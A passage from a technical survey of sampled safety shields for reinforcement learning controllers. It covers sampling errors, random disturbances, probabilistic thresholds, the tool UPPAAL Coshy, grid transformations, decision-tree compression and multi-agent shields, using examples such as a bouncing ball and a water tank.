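| [3, 4) | 2.6, in [2, 3) | 3.7, in [3, 4) | both | both |
| [4, 5) | 3.6, in [3, 4) | 4.7, in [4, 5) | both | "off" |

The last row is wrong. From a level of exactly 4, the pump raises the water to 4.7, so the algorithm records no move from [4, 5) to [5, 6) and the shield allows "on" throughout the cell. But from any level of 4.3 or more, "on" raises the water to 5 or above. The shield therefore lets a controller turn the pump on twice from a level of 4, which raises the water to 5.4.

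Using two supporting points per cell fixes the error. The upper point lies just below 5, and the pump raises it to just below 5.7, so the algorithm now records the move to [5, 6). The algorithm also finds every other move in the tank. Each action shifts a cell up or down without stretching it, so the shifted cell overlaps exactly two grid cells, with one end in each.

Missing moves can never make a shield stricter. Suppose we compute W for a full relation and for a reduced one that contains only some of its moves. Both computations start from the same set Φ. Suppose that after some number of rounds, every cell left under the full relation is also left under the reduced one. A cell that survives the next round under the full relation has an action whose moves all lead to remaining cells. The reduced relation has the same moves for that action or fewer, so the cell survives there too. The winning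 region of the reduced relation therefore contains that of the full relation, and its most permissive strategy allows at least the same actions in every cell.

A sampled shield thus allows every action that the exact game on the same grid would allow, and perhaps some unsafe ones. If the sampled game has no safe action at the starting state, neither does the exact game on that grid, so simulating more points cannot help and the user needs a different grid.

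Brorholt compared the ball's shield at 16 and at 256 points per cell. The two differed in 88 of 520,000 cells, and the shield with more points was stricter. This direction follows from the proof above if the 16 points are among the 256, as they are with UPPAAL Coshy's spacing. But a larger n does not always keep the old points. The algorithm tests the middle of each side of a cell with n = 3 but not with n = 4, so it can miss a move at n = 4 that it found at n = 3.

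### When a missing move matters

Most missing moves don't affect the shield. With one point per cell, the algorithm misses eight of the tank's 16 moves, but only one of these omissions changes the shield. The other seven moves lead to safe cells, so recording them would not have blocked any action. Missing a move to an unsafe cell also has no effect if the algorithm has recorded another move to an unsafe cell from the same cell under the same action, because the shield already blocks that action.

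The soundness proof applies to any run whose moves are all in the sampled relation. So if a run starts in a safe cell, follows the shield and still becomes unsafe, at some point it must have made a move that the algorithm missed, from a safe cell to an unsafe one under an allowed action. After that, the shield may have no safe action left, even if the system has not yet failed.

Brorholt and colleagues give two reasons why their shields nevertheless do well in tests. One is that more supporting points can make the relation accurate. This is plausible when the motion is smooth and the cells are small, because the points of a cell then stay in a roughly regular pattern as they move. In the thesis, a square of points from the ball's state space becomes a parallelogram after one period of free flight, and the corners of the original cell become the corners of the parallelogram. A jump can break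 this pattern, because neighbouring states may behave quite differently if only one of them triggers it.

The other reason is that the moves connect whole cells, so small errors in the relation often leave the shield unchanged. The thesis also expresses the hope that the grid's excess caution might correct for a few missing moves. This sometimes happens, as the harmless omissions in the tank show. But caution in one cell does not make up for a missing move in another, and nothing directs the grid's caution to where it is needed. In [4, 5), the exact game is too cautious between 4 and 4.3, while the game with one sample is too permissive from 4.3 upwards. The algorithm makes one decision for the whole cell, and with one sample that decision was wrong because the algorithm never simulated the dangerous part.

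### What the simulator has to provide

The algorithm uses only the final state of each run, so it does not need the equations that produced it. It needs only a program that takes a state and an action and returns the state at the next decision. The set-based Euler method, by contrast, requires the equations. UPPAAL Coshy accepts any model that UPPAAL can simulate, including models that call general C code. Donzé likewise notes that most of his and Maler's techniques work for black boxes.

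The simulator must be able to start from any state in the grid. Data recorded from a machine in normal operation are not enough, because they contain few states close to failure, and those states determine where the shield has to intervene. An engineer also usually can't start a real machine in each of 500,000 cells, half of them dangerous. The method therefore needs a model, although nobody has to analyse it.

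The state must also include everything that affects what happens next. For example, a grid for Alshiekh and colleagues' tank needs a dimension for the time since the last switch as well as one for the water level, because that time determines how soon the valve can close. If the grid leaves out the time, the simulation has to use a preset value for it, and every sample with the same water level starts from that same value.

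Finally, the simulator has to be accurate. Brorholt and colleagues (2025) call the sampled relation an underapproximation only if the simulator is numerically sound. A small numerical error near the edge of a cell can put a final state in the wrong cell, which adds a false move and may hide a real one. For the ball, Brorholt calculated each flight and bounce from exact formulas instead of using the usual simulation in tiny time steps. They then checked the program by simulating the same ball with different intervals between decisions, from a thousandth of a second upwards, and all the results fell on the same path.

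## Random disturbances: worst case or probability threshold

The tank's pump always changes the level by the same amount, so one simulation from each supporting point is enough. The ball loses a random share of its speed at each bounce, so two simulations from the same state can end in different cells. The algorithm therefore needs a rule for choosing the random values, and the shield's guarantee depends on that rule.

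### Worst case over a bounded range

The exact transition relation includes every outcome with positive density, however improbable. Brorholt and colleagues (2023) suggest two ways to cover a disturbance that has a bounded range. One is to treat each random quantity as an extra dimension, like height or velocity, and sample it evenly. With r random quantities, each cell needs n^(k+r) simulations per action instead of n^k. In the random walk, both the distance and the duration of a move are random, so with n = 4 each cell needs 256 simulations per action instead of 16.

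The other way is to simulate only the most harmful value, if the user knows it. For the ball, this is the greatest loss of speed, so every bounce multiplies the speed by 0.85. A ball that leaves the ground more slowly is lower at every moment until it lands again, so it is harder to hit. This method needs only one simulation per supporting point, but some systems have no single worst value. If an oil tank must neither overflow nor run dry, high consumption is the worst case when the tank is nearly empty, and low consumption is the worst case when it is nearly full.

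If the resulting relation contains every real move, the shield is safe against every sequence of disturbances within the range, for runs of any length. (Evenly spaced samples can miss moves that start between them.) Only the range of the disturbances matters, so the guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong or the disturbances depend on one another, as when a gust of wind lasts for several decisions.

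### Noise without a bound

Many models use Gaussian noise, which has no largest value. Suppose each step of the small tank adds Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 to the level. Any level can then follow any other, so every cell has a move to every cell, including the unsafe ones, under both actions. The first round of the algorithm removes all four cells, leaving no safe strategy. Yet if the pump is off at a level of 3, the level falls below 1 only if the noise is more than 16 standard deviations below its mean. The probability of this is below 10⁻⁵⁷, but the game treats it like any other move.

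The problem also arises in systems other than the tank. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023) note in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* that when random noise is added to a system's state, it is generally impossible to guarantee that every run stays safe.

One remedy is to cut off the noise at a stated bound and solve the worst-case game within it. If the noise in the tank always stays below 0.4 in magnitude, the exact game has a safe strategy. It turns the pump on in [1, 2), turns it off in [3, 4) and [4, 5), and allows either in [2, 3). Gaussian noise exceeds this bound, which is four standard deviations, with a probability of about 0.0063% per decision. The tank can become unsafe only if the noise exceeds the bound, so the risk over 100 decisions is at most 0.63%. A worst-case shield can therefore also bound the probability of becoming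 unsafe during a run of limited length.

### Random draws and their hidden cut-off

UPPAAL Coshy instead lets the simulator draw random values from their distributions, and runs the simulator m times from each supporting point. The developers chose this approach because UPPAAL models can express randomness in so many ways that they found it difficult to detect automatically. It also works for unbounded distributions. Brorholt and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the draws may miss some corner cases. They think the tool could sample many sources of randomness systematically, but leave this to future work.

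They set m to 20 for the random walk and for a power converter, because the outcomes of actions vary widely in both. In two dimensions, n = 3 and m = 20 give 3² × 20 = 180 draws per cell and action. If an outcome has probability p from every supporting point, all 180 draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^180:

| Probability of the outcome in one draw | Chance that all 180 draws miss it | Repetitions m needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
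|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01% | 7 |
| 1% | 16% | 34 |
| 0.1% | 84% | 333 |
| 0.01% | 98% | 3,329 |

The chance of a miss is higher if only some of the points can produce the outcome. For example, if an outcome has a probability of 1% from one corner of the cell and is impossible from the other points, only 20 draws count, and there is an 82% chance that they all miss it. Brorholt and colleagues considered the ball's randomness slight and used n = 3 and m = 1 for it. In a cell where the ball bounces from all nine points, there is a 39% chance that none of the nine draws falls in the worst tenth of the range.

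Random draws therefore impose a probability cut-off that nobody has chosen. With 180 draws, the algorithm has about a 50% chance of missing an outcome whose probability is 0.4%. It usually finds much more probable outcomes and misses much less probable ones. The cut-off depends on n, m and chance, so two runs of the tool on the same model can produce different shields. The shield does not record which outcomes the draws missed.

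For the tank with Gaussian noise, with n = 3 and m = 20, the algorithm produces the same shield as for the tank without noise about 97% of the time. In most other cases, a noise draw from just below level 4 makes the tank overflow with the pump on, so the shield forbids "on" in [3, 4).

With a million draws per point, however, the shield will almost certainly allow nothing. About one draw in 32,000 raises the level by more than 0.4. From just below 5, such a draw makes the tank overflow even with the pump off, so the algorithm removes [4, 5). It then removes [3, 4), [2, 3) and finally [1, 2) because of similar draws.

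Taking more random samples brings the shield closer to the exact solution when the noise is bounded. If the noise is unbounded, the exact solution may allow no actions, and sampling then produces a shield only because it misses some possible transitions. Stating a bound and sampling evenly within it avoids this problem and lets the user calculate the risk from noise outside the bound, which the shield ignores.

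### Why a limit on each decision is not enough

An explicit threshold replaces the accidental cut-off with a chosen number λ, and the probability of ever becoming unsafe must be at most λ. To enforce this, the shield needs the probability of each move, or at least an interval that contains it. A list of possible moves is not enough, because it does not distinguish a one-in-a-million move from a certain one. With unbounded noise, the run must also be finite. Every decision in the noisy tank carries some tiny risk, so a tank that operates forever will fail with probability 1 under any strategy.

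The simplest approach is to limit the risk of each decision, but small risks add up. The ball's player makes 1,200 decisions in 120 s, so a risk of 0.1% at each one amounts to a 70% risk over the whole run. Limiting the risk of each decision to 1/1,200 of 1%, or about 0.0008%, would keep the total below 1% if an action within the limit always exists. But this limit is needlessly strict, because it forbids a slightly riskier action even when the run has involved no risk so far.

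*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tests a shield that allows an action if the system can then stay safe for h steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action meets this condition, the shield allows those that are nearly as safe as the safest one. It has no memory, so it ignores the risks already taken in a run. Increasing h helps only if h becomes large enough.

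In one simulated task, an agent collected rewards near a gravity well and had to avoid crashing into it. The final strategies were unsafe in 47.1% of episodes with h = 6, in 4.0% with h = 100 and in 1.5% with h = 200. The average reward fell from 24.6 to 8.3 and then to 1.2. In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, both 100 steps long. With h = 75 or less, 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield, while with h = 100 none were. These shields had to estimate the probabilities during training, so some of the remaining risk may come from estimation errors.

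### What no threshold shield can do

An ordinary shield, which corresponds to a threshold of λ = 0, keeps every agent safe and never interferes with an agent whose strategy is already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every λ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state process for which no shield can do both.

In their example for λ = 0.5, the agent first moves at random to state A or state B, each with probability ½. In each state, one action is harmless and the other certainly leads to disaster. A strategy that takes the disastrous action in either state alone stays within the limit, but one that takes it in both always fails.

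Suppose the agent chooses the disastrous action in A. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done in B. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the first safe strategy. If it allows the action, it has to block the disastrous action in B, which interferes with the second.

Heck and colleagues therefore propose shields that weaken one of the two properties. Unlike the shields described so far, these use the history of the run. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every branch it did not visit. It never interferes with a safe strategy, but an agent may exceed the limit. The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on those branches. It keeps the agent within the limit, but in their tests it allowed only the actions that an ordinary shield allows.

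A saturated shield lies between these two. It keeps to the limit, and it could not allow any further strategy without breaking it. There are usually many such shields, because a shield can permit the disastrous action in A or in B. Heck and colleagues approach one by starting from an ordinary shield and adding choices from the agent's logs, as long as the total risk stays within λ. They tried this on a simulated drone delivery with λ = 0.2, using an agent that cared only about reward:

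| Shield | Probability of disaster | Share of the agent's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary shield | 0% | 20.7% |
| Limit on the added risk of each action | 24.0% | 100% |
| Shield built from logs | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The limit on each action had no effect, although the agent exceeded the separate limit on the whole run. The benefit of a threshold varies. In a power-management task with λ = 0.01, the shield built from logs allowed 79.2% of the agent's choices, while the ordinary shield allowed 77.1%.

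Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get both properties by having the agent manage a risk budget, which starts at λ. With each action, the agent proposes a budget for each possible next state. The shield allows the choice only if the expected next budget is no greater than the current one and each next state's budget covers its unavoidable risk. In the example above, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to A and 0 to B, which averages 0.5. The shield then allows the disastrous action in A and blocks it in B.

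They prove that this shield allows every safe strategy and no unsafe ones. This does not contradict the result of Heck and colleagues, because the agent now announces how much risk it will take on branches that it may never visit. The drawback is that the learner must also learn how to distribute the budget. The proof also covers models that give only a set of possible values for each probability. For these models, the shield calculates the expected budget using the most harmful values in the set.

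### From continuous states to intervals

These threshold shields require probabilities for a manageable number of states. A grid does not supply a single probability for each move, because the same move can carry different risks from different states in one cell. In the noisy tank, turning the pump on has a 0.13% chance of causing an overflow from just below level 4, but practically no chance from level 3.

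Jaeger, Bacci and colleagues (2020), in *Approximating Euclidean by Imprecise Markov Decision Processes*, therefore keep the whole range of probabilities. For each cell C and action a, they define the set

T*(C, a) = { distribution over the next cells after taking a in s : s in C },

together with the limits of such distributions. At each step, an imaginary opponent picks one distribution from the set. An opponent that tries to raise the expected cost gives an upper bound on the cost of the best strategy. One that tries to lower it gives a lower bound.

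As in *Teaching Stratego to Play Ball*, the true cost lies between the bounds, which converge as the cells shrink. The earlier convergence theorem covered only processes that end within a fixed number of steps. Jaeger and colleagues extend it to the first N steps of a longer process, and they conjecture that it also holds for the total cost of endless runs. They also prove that dividing cells further never loosens the bounds. These theorems also apply to safety. If a run costs 1 when it becomes unsafe and 0 otherwise, its expected cost is the probability of failure, so the upper bound can guarantee that this probability stays below a threshold.

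On the random walk, the bounds became tighter as the cell width fell from 0.1 to 0.05 and 0.025. They also revealed errors in UPPAAL Stratego's learned costs, some of which lay outside the bounds. The learned strategy differed most from the calculated ones in states that runs from the usual start seldom reach. But this method needs a full model of the system, not just a simulator.

If the distribution of the noise is known, one can calculate such bounds by dividing the noise into pieces. *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (2023) shows how to choose the pieces well, both for noise that adds to the state and for noise that multiplies it. If the distribution is unknown, Badings and colleagues estimate the probabilities from N samples of the noise. For each action and target cell, they count how many samples would take the system there. From this count they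 calculate an interval that contains the true probability with confidence 1 − β. If none of the N samples reaches the cell, the upper end of the interval is

1 − (β/2N)^(1/N).

With 180 samples and 99% confidence, this is about 5.7%.

Their method avoids differences between the states in a cell by requiring that the motion be linear apart from the noise and that the controller be able to steer every state in the cell to the same target point. Only the noise then determines where the system ends up. This works for an aircraft with finely adjustable thrust, but not for a player who can only hit the ball or leave it alone. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) extends the approach to models with uncertain parameters, where each noise sample leads to a set of possible next states instead of a single one.

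A claim about whole runs requires all the intervals to be correct at once. Badings and colleagues show that this holds with confidence of at least 1 − β × (number of actions) × (number of cells). With 10 actions and 1,000 cells, an overall confidence of 99% requires a β of one in a million.

They also assume that a move has probability zero if no sample produces it. This fits badly with their formula, which gives such a move an upper bound above zero. The assumption can also hide rare unsafe outcomes, as random draws can in UPPAAL Coshy. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, under an additional assumption about the system, enough samples can separate impossible moves from possible ones. Some such assumption is necessary because, for any finite number of samples, an outcome can be too improbable to distinguish reliably from an impossible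 one.

A threshold is easiest to justify when no strategy avoids all risk, or when an ordinary shield would forbid nearly everything useful, as in the drone delivery example. It also turns the accepted risk into a number that people can discuss and compare with other risks. But that number is only as accurate as the estimated probabilities of rare events, which are the hardest to estimate from samples. If engineers know the range of a disturbance better than its distribution, the worst-case game gives them a guarantee based on the range.

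## The tool UPPAAL Coshy and the cost of fine grids

With UPPAAL Coshy, a user can build a sampled shield with one query instead of writing a sampling program for each model. For the bouncing ball, Brorholt and colleagues use this query:

```
strategy shield = acontrol: A[] !Ball.Stop
    { v[-13, 13]:1300, p[0, 11]:550, Ball.location }
```

The keyword `acontrol` requests a strategy computed by approximation. The condition `A[] !Ball.Stop` means that the ball must never enter the location Stop, which it does when it stops bouncing. The braces describe the grid. For each continuous variable, the user gives a lower bound, an upper bound and the number of intervals, so the side length can differ between dimensions. The ball's location has two possible values, in the air or stopped. The grid therefore has 1,300 × 550 × 2 = 1,430,000 cells, with sides of 0.02 in height and velocity. According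 to UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*, only the Coshy version of UPPAAL accepts this query. Once the tool has built the shield, UPPAAL Stratego can learn an efficient strategy under it, as it can under a strategy from TIGA.

### Choices that affect the guarantee

The way the user states the safety property matters, as do the numbers of supporting points and repetitions. Unless the model has a failure location such as Stop, Coshy may miss a small unsafe area between the supporting points, such as an obstacle with a radius of 0.2 in a grid whose cells have sides of 1, with n = 3. A failure location can also catch violations that begin and end between two decisions, if the model enters the location as soon as the system becomes unsafe and never leaves it. Even then, Coshy can record a failure only if a simulation runs into it.

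The grid has to end somewhere, and the system may leave it. A hard hit, for example, can make the ball fall faster than 13 m/s. Coshy sends every such simulation to a single dummy cell that leads only to itself, and the user chooses how to treat that cell:

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| Raise an error (the default) | The tool stops, and the user has to choose other bounds or another option |
| Count the outside as safe | The shield allows actions that leave the grid |
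| Count the outside as unsafe | The shield blocks actions that can leave the grid |
| Decide by sampling | The tool tests states outside the bounds and counts the outside as unsafe if any of them is |

The tool does not check the assumption that states outside the grid are safe. The assumption is reasonable for the ball, because a ball that hits the ground at 13 m/s rises to at least 6.2 m even after the worst bounce, where the player can still reach it. But if a user gave the small water tank a grid from 1 to 5 and chose the same option, every overflow would count as safe and the shield would block nothing.

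For the ball, the sampling option errs in the other direction. It tests states that may be impossible to reach, such as a ball in Stop at a height of 22 m with a velocity of 26 m/s. Because that state is in Stop, the tool treats everything outside the grid as unsafe, and the shield forbids hitting a fast ball.

Users may also leave variables out of the grid. Coshy starts each simulation with these variables preset to their values in the model's initial state. This is harmless for a variable that only records cost, or for one that always has the same value when the controller acts, such as the clock of the ball's player, which is always zero at a decision. In other cases the shield may be unsound. For example, one of Coshy's test models is a water tank whose outflow varies periodically. If a user left time out of the grid and the model started at a moment of low outflow, every simulation would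 begin at that moment. The shield could then let the tank get too low just before the outflow rises.

Coshy also drops the earlier requirement that decisions come at fixed intervals. It runs each simulation until the controller next has a choice, however long that takes. When Brorholt and colleagues let the ball's player act after a random wait of between 0.05 and 0.1 s, the shield changed only slightly. The wait is then another random quantity whose worst values the simulations may miss.

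### How quickly the cost grows

A k-dimensional grid with N intervals per dimension has N^k cells, each with n^k supporting points, where n is the number of points per dimension. Coshy took 218 s to build the ball's shield with n = 3. Adding a third continuous variable with 100 intervals would multiply the number of cells by 100 and the number of points per cell by 3. If the time grew in proportion to the number of simulations, the shield would take about 18 hours. A fourth variable of the same kind would raise this to more than seven months.

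A coarser grid takes less computation, but for the ball it may leave no safe action. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use fewer cells and still obtain a shield.

### Choosing better coordinates

The ball's grid needs such small cells because, as in the random walk, the opponent gains from rounding at every decision. A fall from 7 m spans about 12 decisions, so in the game the ball can lose energy many times on the way down, although a real ball loses none in free flight if we ignore air resistance.

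Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by building the grid in different coordinates. They replace the height with the ball's mechanical energy, which for a mass of 1 kg is

E = gp + ½v², with g = 9.81.

Inserting the height and velocity after t seconds of free flight gives

g(p + vt − ½gt²) + ½(v − gt)² = gp + ½v²,

so the energy stays the same. On a grid of energy and velocity, a ball in free flight therefore stays in the same row of cells. Its energy changes only when it bounces or the player hits it.

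Energy and velocity together determine the ball's height, which is (E − ½v²)/g. Energy alone is not enough, because a ball at rest 5 m up has about the same energy as one moving at 9.9 m/s at ground level, but the player can hit only the first. Energy and height are not enough either, because they determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling. The opponent can then choose the direction at each decision, which makes every cell unsafe.

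In general, a function f converts each state to the new coordinates. To find the moves from a cell, the algorithm takes a point in the cell, converts it back to an ordinary state, simulates one period and converts the result with f. If several states have the same new coordinates, it simulates all of them. In a state s, the shield allows the actions stored for the cell that contains f(s). Brorholt and colleagues prove that this shield is safe for any f, as long as the transition relation contains every real move. A poor choice of f can still make the shield too cautious.

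They tested the idea on three systems:

| System | Coordinates | Cells | Time to build the shield | Nodes in its decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Height and velocity | 520,000 | 19 min | 940 |
| Ball | Energy and velocity | 650 | 1.3 s | 49 |
| Satellite | x and y | 176,400 | 2 min 41 s | 4,913 |
| Satellite | Angle and radius | 27,300 | 10 s | 544 |
| Cart-pole | Angle and angular velocity | 900 | 0.51 s | 99 |
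| Cart-pole | Angle and adjusted angular velocity | 400 | 0.24 s | 32 |

The satellite example extends the earlier one of a point circling the origin. At each decision the satellite can keep its radius or change it by 1%, and it must avoid several disc-shaped obstacles while staying within 2 units of the centre. In polar coordinates (angle and radius), a satellite that keeps its radius moves along a row of cells. The edge of the central obstacle also has a constant radius, so the grid can follow it exactly. The grid in x and y had over six times as many cells, but its shield still ruled out a large area around that obstacle where keeping the same radius is safe. The smaller obstacles still require fairly small cells in polar coordinates, which may explain why the reduction in cells is smaller than for the ball.

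These two transformations rely on a quantity that stays constant when the controller does nothing. Brorholt and colleagues knew of no such quantity that would help with the cart-pole, where the controller pushes a cart left or right every 0.02 s to keep the pole standing on it within 12 degrees of upright. The pole's motion depends on the push but not on the cart's position or velocity, so the shield needs only the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω.

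A grid of 30 × 30 cells gives a usable shield for the cart-pole, but with 20 × 20 cells the algorithm removes every cell. The researchers therefore stopped the algorithm on the smaller grid after three rounds, when the remaining cells still showed roughly where each action is safe. For each angle, they took the midpoint between the upper and lower boundaries of this area, and fitted a curve to the midpoints:

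q(θ) = −141.6953θ³ − 4.5508θ.

They then replaced ω with ω − q(θ), which straightens the boundaries, and 20 × 20 cells were enough. This is weaker evidence than the other two cases because the original shield took only half a second to build, and the researchers still had to choose the number of rounds and the form of the curve. They plan to develop these steps into a general method.

None of the transformed shields is an exact copy of the original. Brorholt and colleagues chose the grids by eye so that plots of the original and transformed shields looked similar, and neither shield is always more permissive than the other.

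The transformed shields are also subject to sampling error. For the ball, one new cell replaces 800 old ones on average, so the same number of supporting points per cell leaves much wider gaps between the points. But because there are fewer cells, each could be tested with 800 times as many points without increasing the total number of simulations.

Coshy users can apply a transformation by adding two functions to the model, one for each direction. With energy coordinates, the tool built a shield for the ball in 5 seconds, using 25 intervals for energy and 26 for velocity. It counted 1,300 cells because it also distinguishes the ball's two locations.

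### Merging cells into a decision tree

A controller also has to store its shield, often in a small embedded computer. Neighbouring cells usually allow the same actions, so a decision tree can store the shield in much less space. Each inner node compares one variable with a constant, and each leaf contains a set of allowed actions.

Ashok and colleagues had already compressed their cruise-control strategy in this way. A standard learning algorithm gives each leaf the answer that is right for most of its states, which could allow an action that is unsafe in the others. Ashok and colleagues instead let a leaf allow an action only if the original strategy allows it in every state in that leaf. The resulting tree had only 2,713 nodes.

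Merging two leaves and keeping only the actions that both allow can shrink a tree further. The result is still safe but more restrictive. After two rounds of merging, the cruise-control tree had 1,267 nodes, but the total expected distance between the cars was 61% greater.

Brorholt and colleagues developed an algorithm called CAAP (Coarsify Axis-Aligned Partitionings) that makes a shield smaller without changing it. CAAP starts from one cell and expands it into a larger box, called a region, one step at a time. An expansion must satisfy three rules:

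1. All cells in the region allow the same set of actions.
2. The region does not overlap any region that is already finished.
3. If the region covers only part of a box from the original division, the rest of that box is still a single box.

For the small water tank, CAAP would merge [2, 3) and [3, 4), where both actions are allowed, and leave the other two cells unchanged.

The third rule prevents an expansion from increasing the total number of boxes. It has no effect on a regular grid, because each step takes in whole cells, but it matters when CAAP runs again on its own output, whose boxes differ in size. If an expansion breaks this rule, CAAP tries to extend the region to the far side of the box that the expansion cut. If that fails, or if an expansion breaks either of the other rules, CAAP stops expanding the region in that dimension. When it can't expand the region in any dimension,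 it starts another.

A second algorithm then turns the regions into a decision tree. It looks for comparisons that split the regions into two groups of similar size while cutting through as few of them as possible. The whole process can be repeated, but most of the reduction comes from the first pass. CAAP does not guarantee the smallest result, partly because it chooses the order of the dimensions at random.

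The four shields in the Coshy benchmark, none of which failed in 10,000 test runs, became much smaller:

| System | n | m | Cells | Time to build the shield | Regions | Time to merge the cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 3 | 1 | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 | 53 s |
| Power converter | 3 | 20 | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 4 | 20 | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 | 1.5 s |
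| Water tank | 3 | 1 | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 | 0.1 s |

In energy coordinates, CAAP reduced the ball's 1,300 cells to 79 regions. Part of this reduction was easy because half of the cells are in the location Stop, where every cell is unsafe.

CAAP's decision tree allows exactly the same actions as the grid in every state, so it neither adds nor removes errors. If sampling has missed a dangerous move, the tree will allow the same unsafe action as the grid. CAAP also does not reduce the computation needed to build the shield, since it can start only when the full grid is finished.

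### Separate shields for several agents

Systems with several controllers, or agents, have many variables, so a single shield for the whole system quickly becomes too large. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, instead compute a separate shield for each agent, using only the variables the agent can observe.

One of the two case studies is a line of cars. The front car drives at random. Every second, each of the other cars brakes, coasts or accelerates, and it must keep the gap to the car ahead between 0 and 200 m. If two cars collide, both stop and can no longer be controlled. A car in the middle cannot guarantee its own safety, because the car behind may hit it and leave it unable to keep the right distance from the car ahead.

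Assume-guarantee reasoning solves this problem by letting one shield rely on what another guarantees. The rear car has no car behind it, so its shield needs no assumptions. The next car's shield may assume that the rear car will not hit it, and so on towards the front. In general, the researchers number the agents and give each agent i a safety property φᵢ, which its shield must guarantee assuming that φ₁ to φᵢ₋₁ hold. They prove that the shields together guarantee all the properties if the shields always leave at least one joint action available.

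The fixed order is needed to avoid circular reasoning. Suppose two robots are each guaranteed to act safely as long as the other does. If both act unsafely at the same moment, neither guarantee is violated.

With three cars, the researchers stopped computing a joint shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 m, the joint shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 s. With the full 200 m maximum gap, one car's shield took 6.5 s, and all nine controlled cars in a line of ten could use copies of it.

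In the other case study, ten chemical production units pass material to one another and to two consumers. No unit may overflow, and the two that supply the consumers must not run dry. One of these two can't guarantee on its own that it won't run dry, because its outside supplier delivers too little to meet the highest demand. The researchers therefore required that no unit run dry, so that each could rely on the units that supply it. Computing all the shields took less than a second.

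Separate shields can be stricter than a joint one. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the result is unsafe only if both choose 1. If each shield has to allow for anything the other agent might do, both must forbid 1. But if the second agent commits to 0, the first can safely choose 1, which may increase the team's reward.

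They call a set of these commitments, one per agent, a contract. Unlike the ordered method, theirs lets the commitments depend on one another in a circle. This circularity is sound because the method checks the whole contract at once. In each state, it gives every agent a set of allowed actions and verifies that every combination of these actions keeps all the commitments and leads to a state from which they can still be kept. The method also searches for contracts automatically, whereas Brorholt and colleagues had to write the agents' properties by hand. In three of six test environments, no ordinary separate shields existed for the safety requirement, but the search found valid contracts.

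Checking a contract involves the states of the whole system and a record of each agent's commitments, which brings back the exponential growth that separate shields were meant to avoid. Adalat and colleagues also used the line of cars as a test, but with only three cars, speeds of 0 to 2 m/s and gaps of up to 20 m. Their search considered 12,001 possible contracts and found 22 valid ones.

Both proofs require a finite model that includes every possible move. Brorholt and colleagues used discretized versions of their two systems and left continuous ones to future work. In a thesis summary on the *Personal Website of Astrid Horn Brorholt*, Brorholt writes that the multi-agent method can be combined with the shields for hybrid systems. But if those shields come from sampling, one missing move can affect several agents. If the rear car's shield wrongly allows it to hit the next car, the assumption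 behind that car's shield no longer holds, and the assumptions behind the shields further forward may fail too.

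## Controlled tests against the true dynamics and a reachability tool

One missing move can make a sampled shield unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues (2023) used the bouncing ball to measure how many moves the sampling misses and how much computation it would take to miss none. They first checked the sampled transition relation against random simulated moves, then built the same kind of shield with a reachability tool, which may add false moves but leaves out no real ones. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2024) have published the code for these experiments, the longest of which runs for about 80 hours.

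### How many moves the sampling finds

In the first experiment, the researchers limited the ball to heights from 0 to 15 m and velocities from −15 to 15 m/s, and built the sampled relation for several values of γ and n. They then drew 100 million random states, chose a random action in each and simulated one period. The accuracy is the share of simulations whose move from starting cell to final cell was already in the relation.

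Three supporting points per dimension gave accuracy above 99% when γ was 1 or below. Smaller cells and more points both raised accuracy, but adding points had the larger effect.

The ball's free flight suggests why. In one period, a state (p, v) moves to about (p + 0.1v − 0.049, v − 0.981). This turns a square cell into a parallelogram that leans sideways by a tenth of the cell's width. The parallelogram has the same shape at every γ and usually overlaps four cells. With one supporting point, the algorithm finds only one of them, however small the cells are. With a point in each corner, it can miss a cell only if the parallelogram overlaps that cell in a thin sliver along a slanted side. Smaller cells help mainly because less of the state space then lies in cells where only some states bounce.

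With 100 million tests, the standard error of a 99% accuracy is about 0.001 percentage points. But the tests provide little information about any single cell. At γ = 0.01 the grid has 4.5 million cells, so each combination of cell and action gets about 11 tests, fewer than the 16 simulations used for each one during construction with n = 4.

The average also weights every miss equally, whether or not it affects safety. Fewer than 3% of the states in the test area lead to a bounce within one period, so the relation could miss a third of the moves that involve a bounce and still be 99% accurate.

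The test probably leaves out randomness as well. About 18% of the simulated actions are hits on a rising ball at least 4 m up. Such a hit gives the ball a random speed, whose range spans 37 cells on average at γ = 0.02. Three sampled values could reach only a few of those cells, which would keep the accuracy well below 99%. The researchers must therefore have fixed the random values, presumably at the worst case. If so, the experiment measures the errors caused by gaps between starting points, but not those caused by random outcomes that sampling misses.

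### How JuliaReach finds the successor cells

The second experiment used the reachability tool JuliaReach, a toolbox for calculating with whole sets of states (Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues, 2019). Rather than simulating single points, it starts from an entire cell and computes a reach tube, a sequence of sets that together contain every possible trajectory from that cell. Brorholt and colleagues replaced the ball's probabilities with nondeterministic choices, so the tube covers every bounce in the permitted range.

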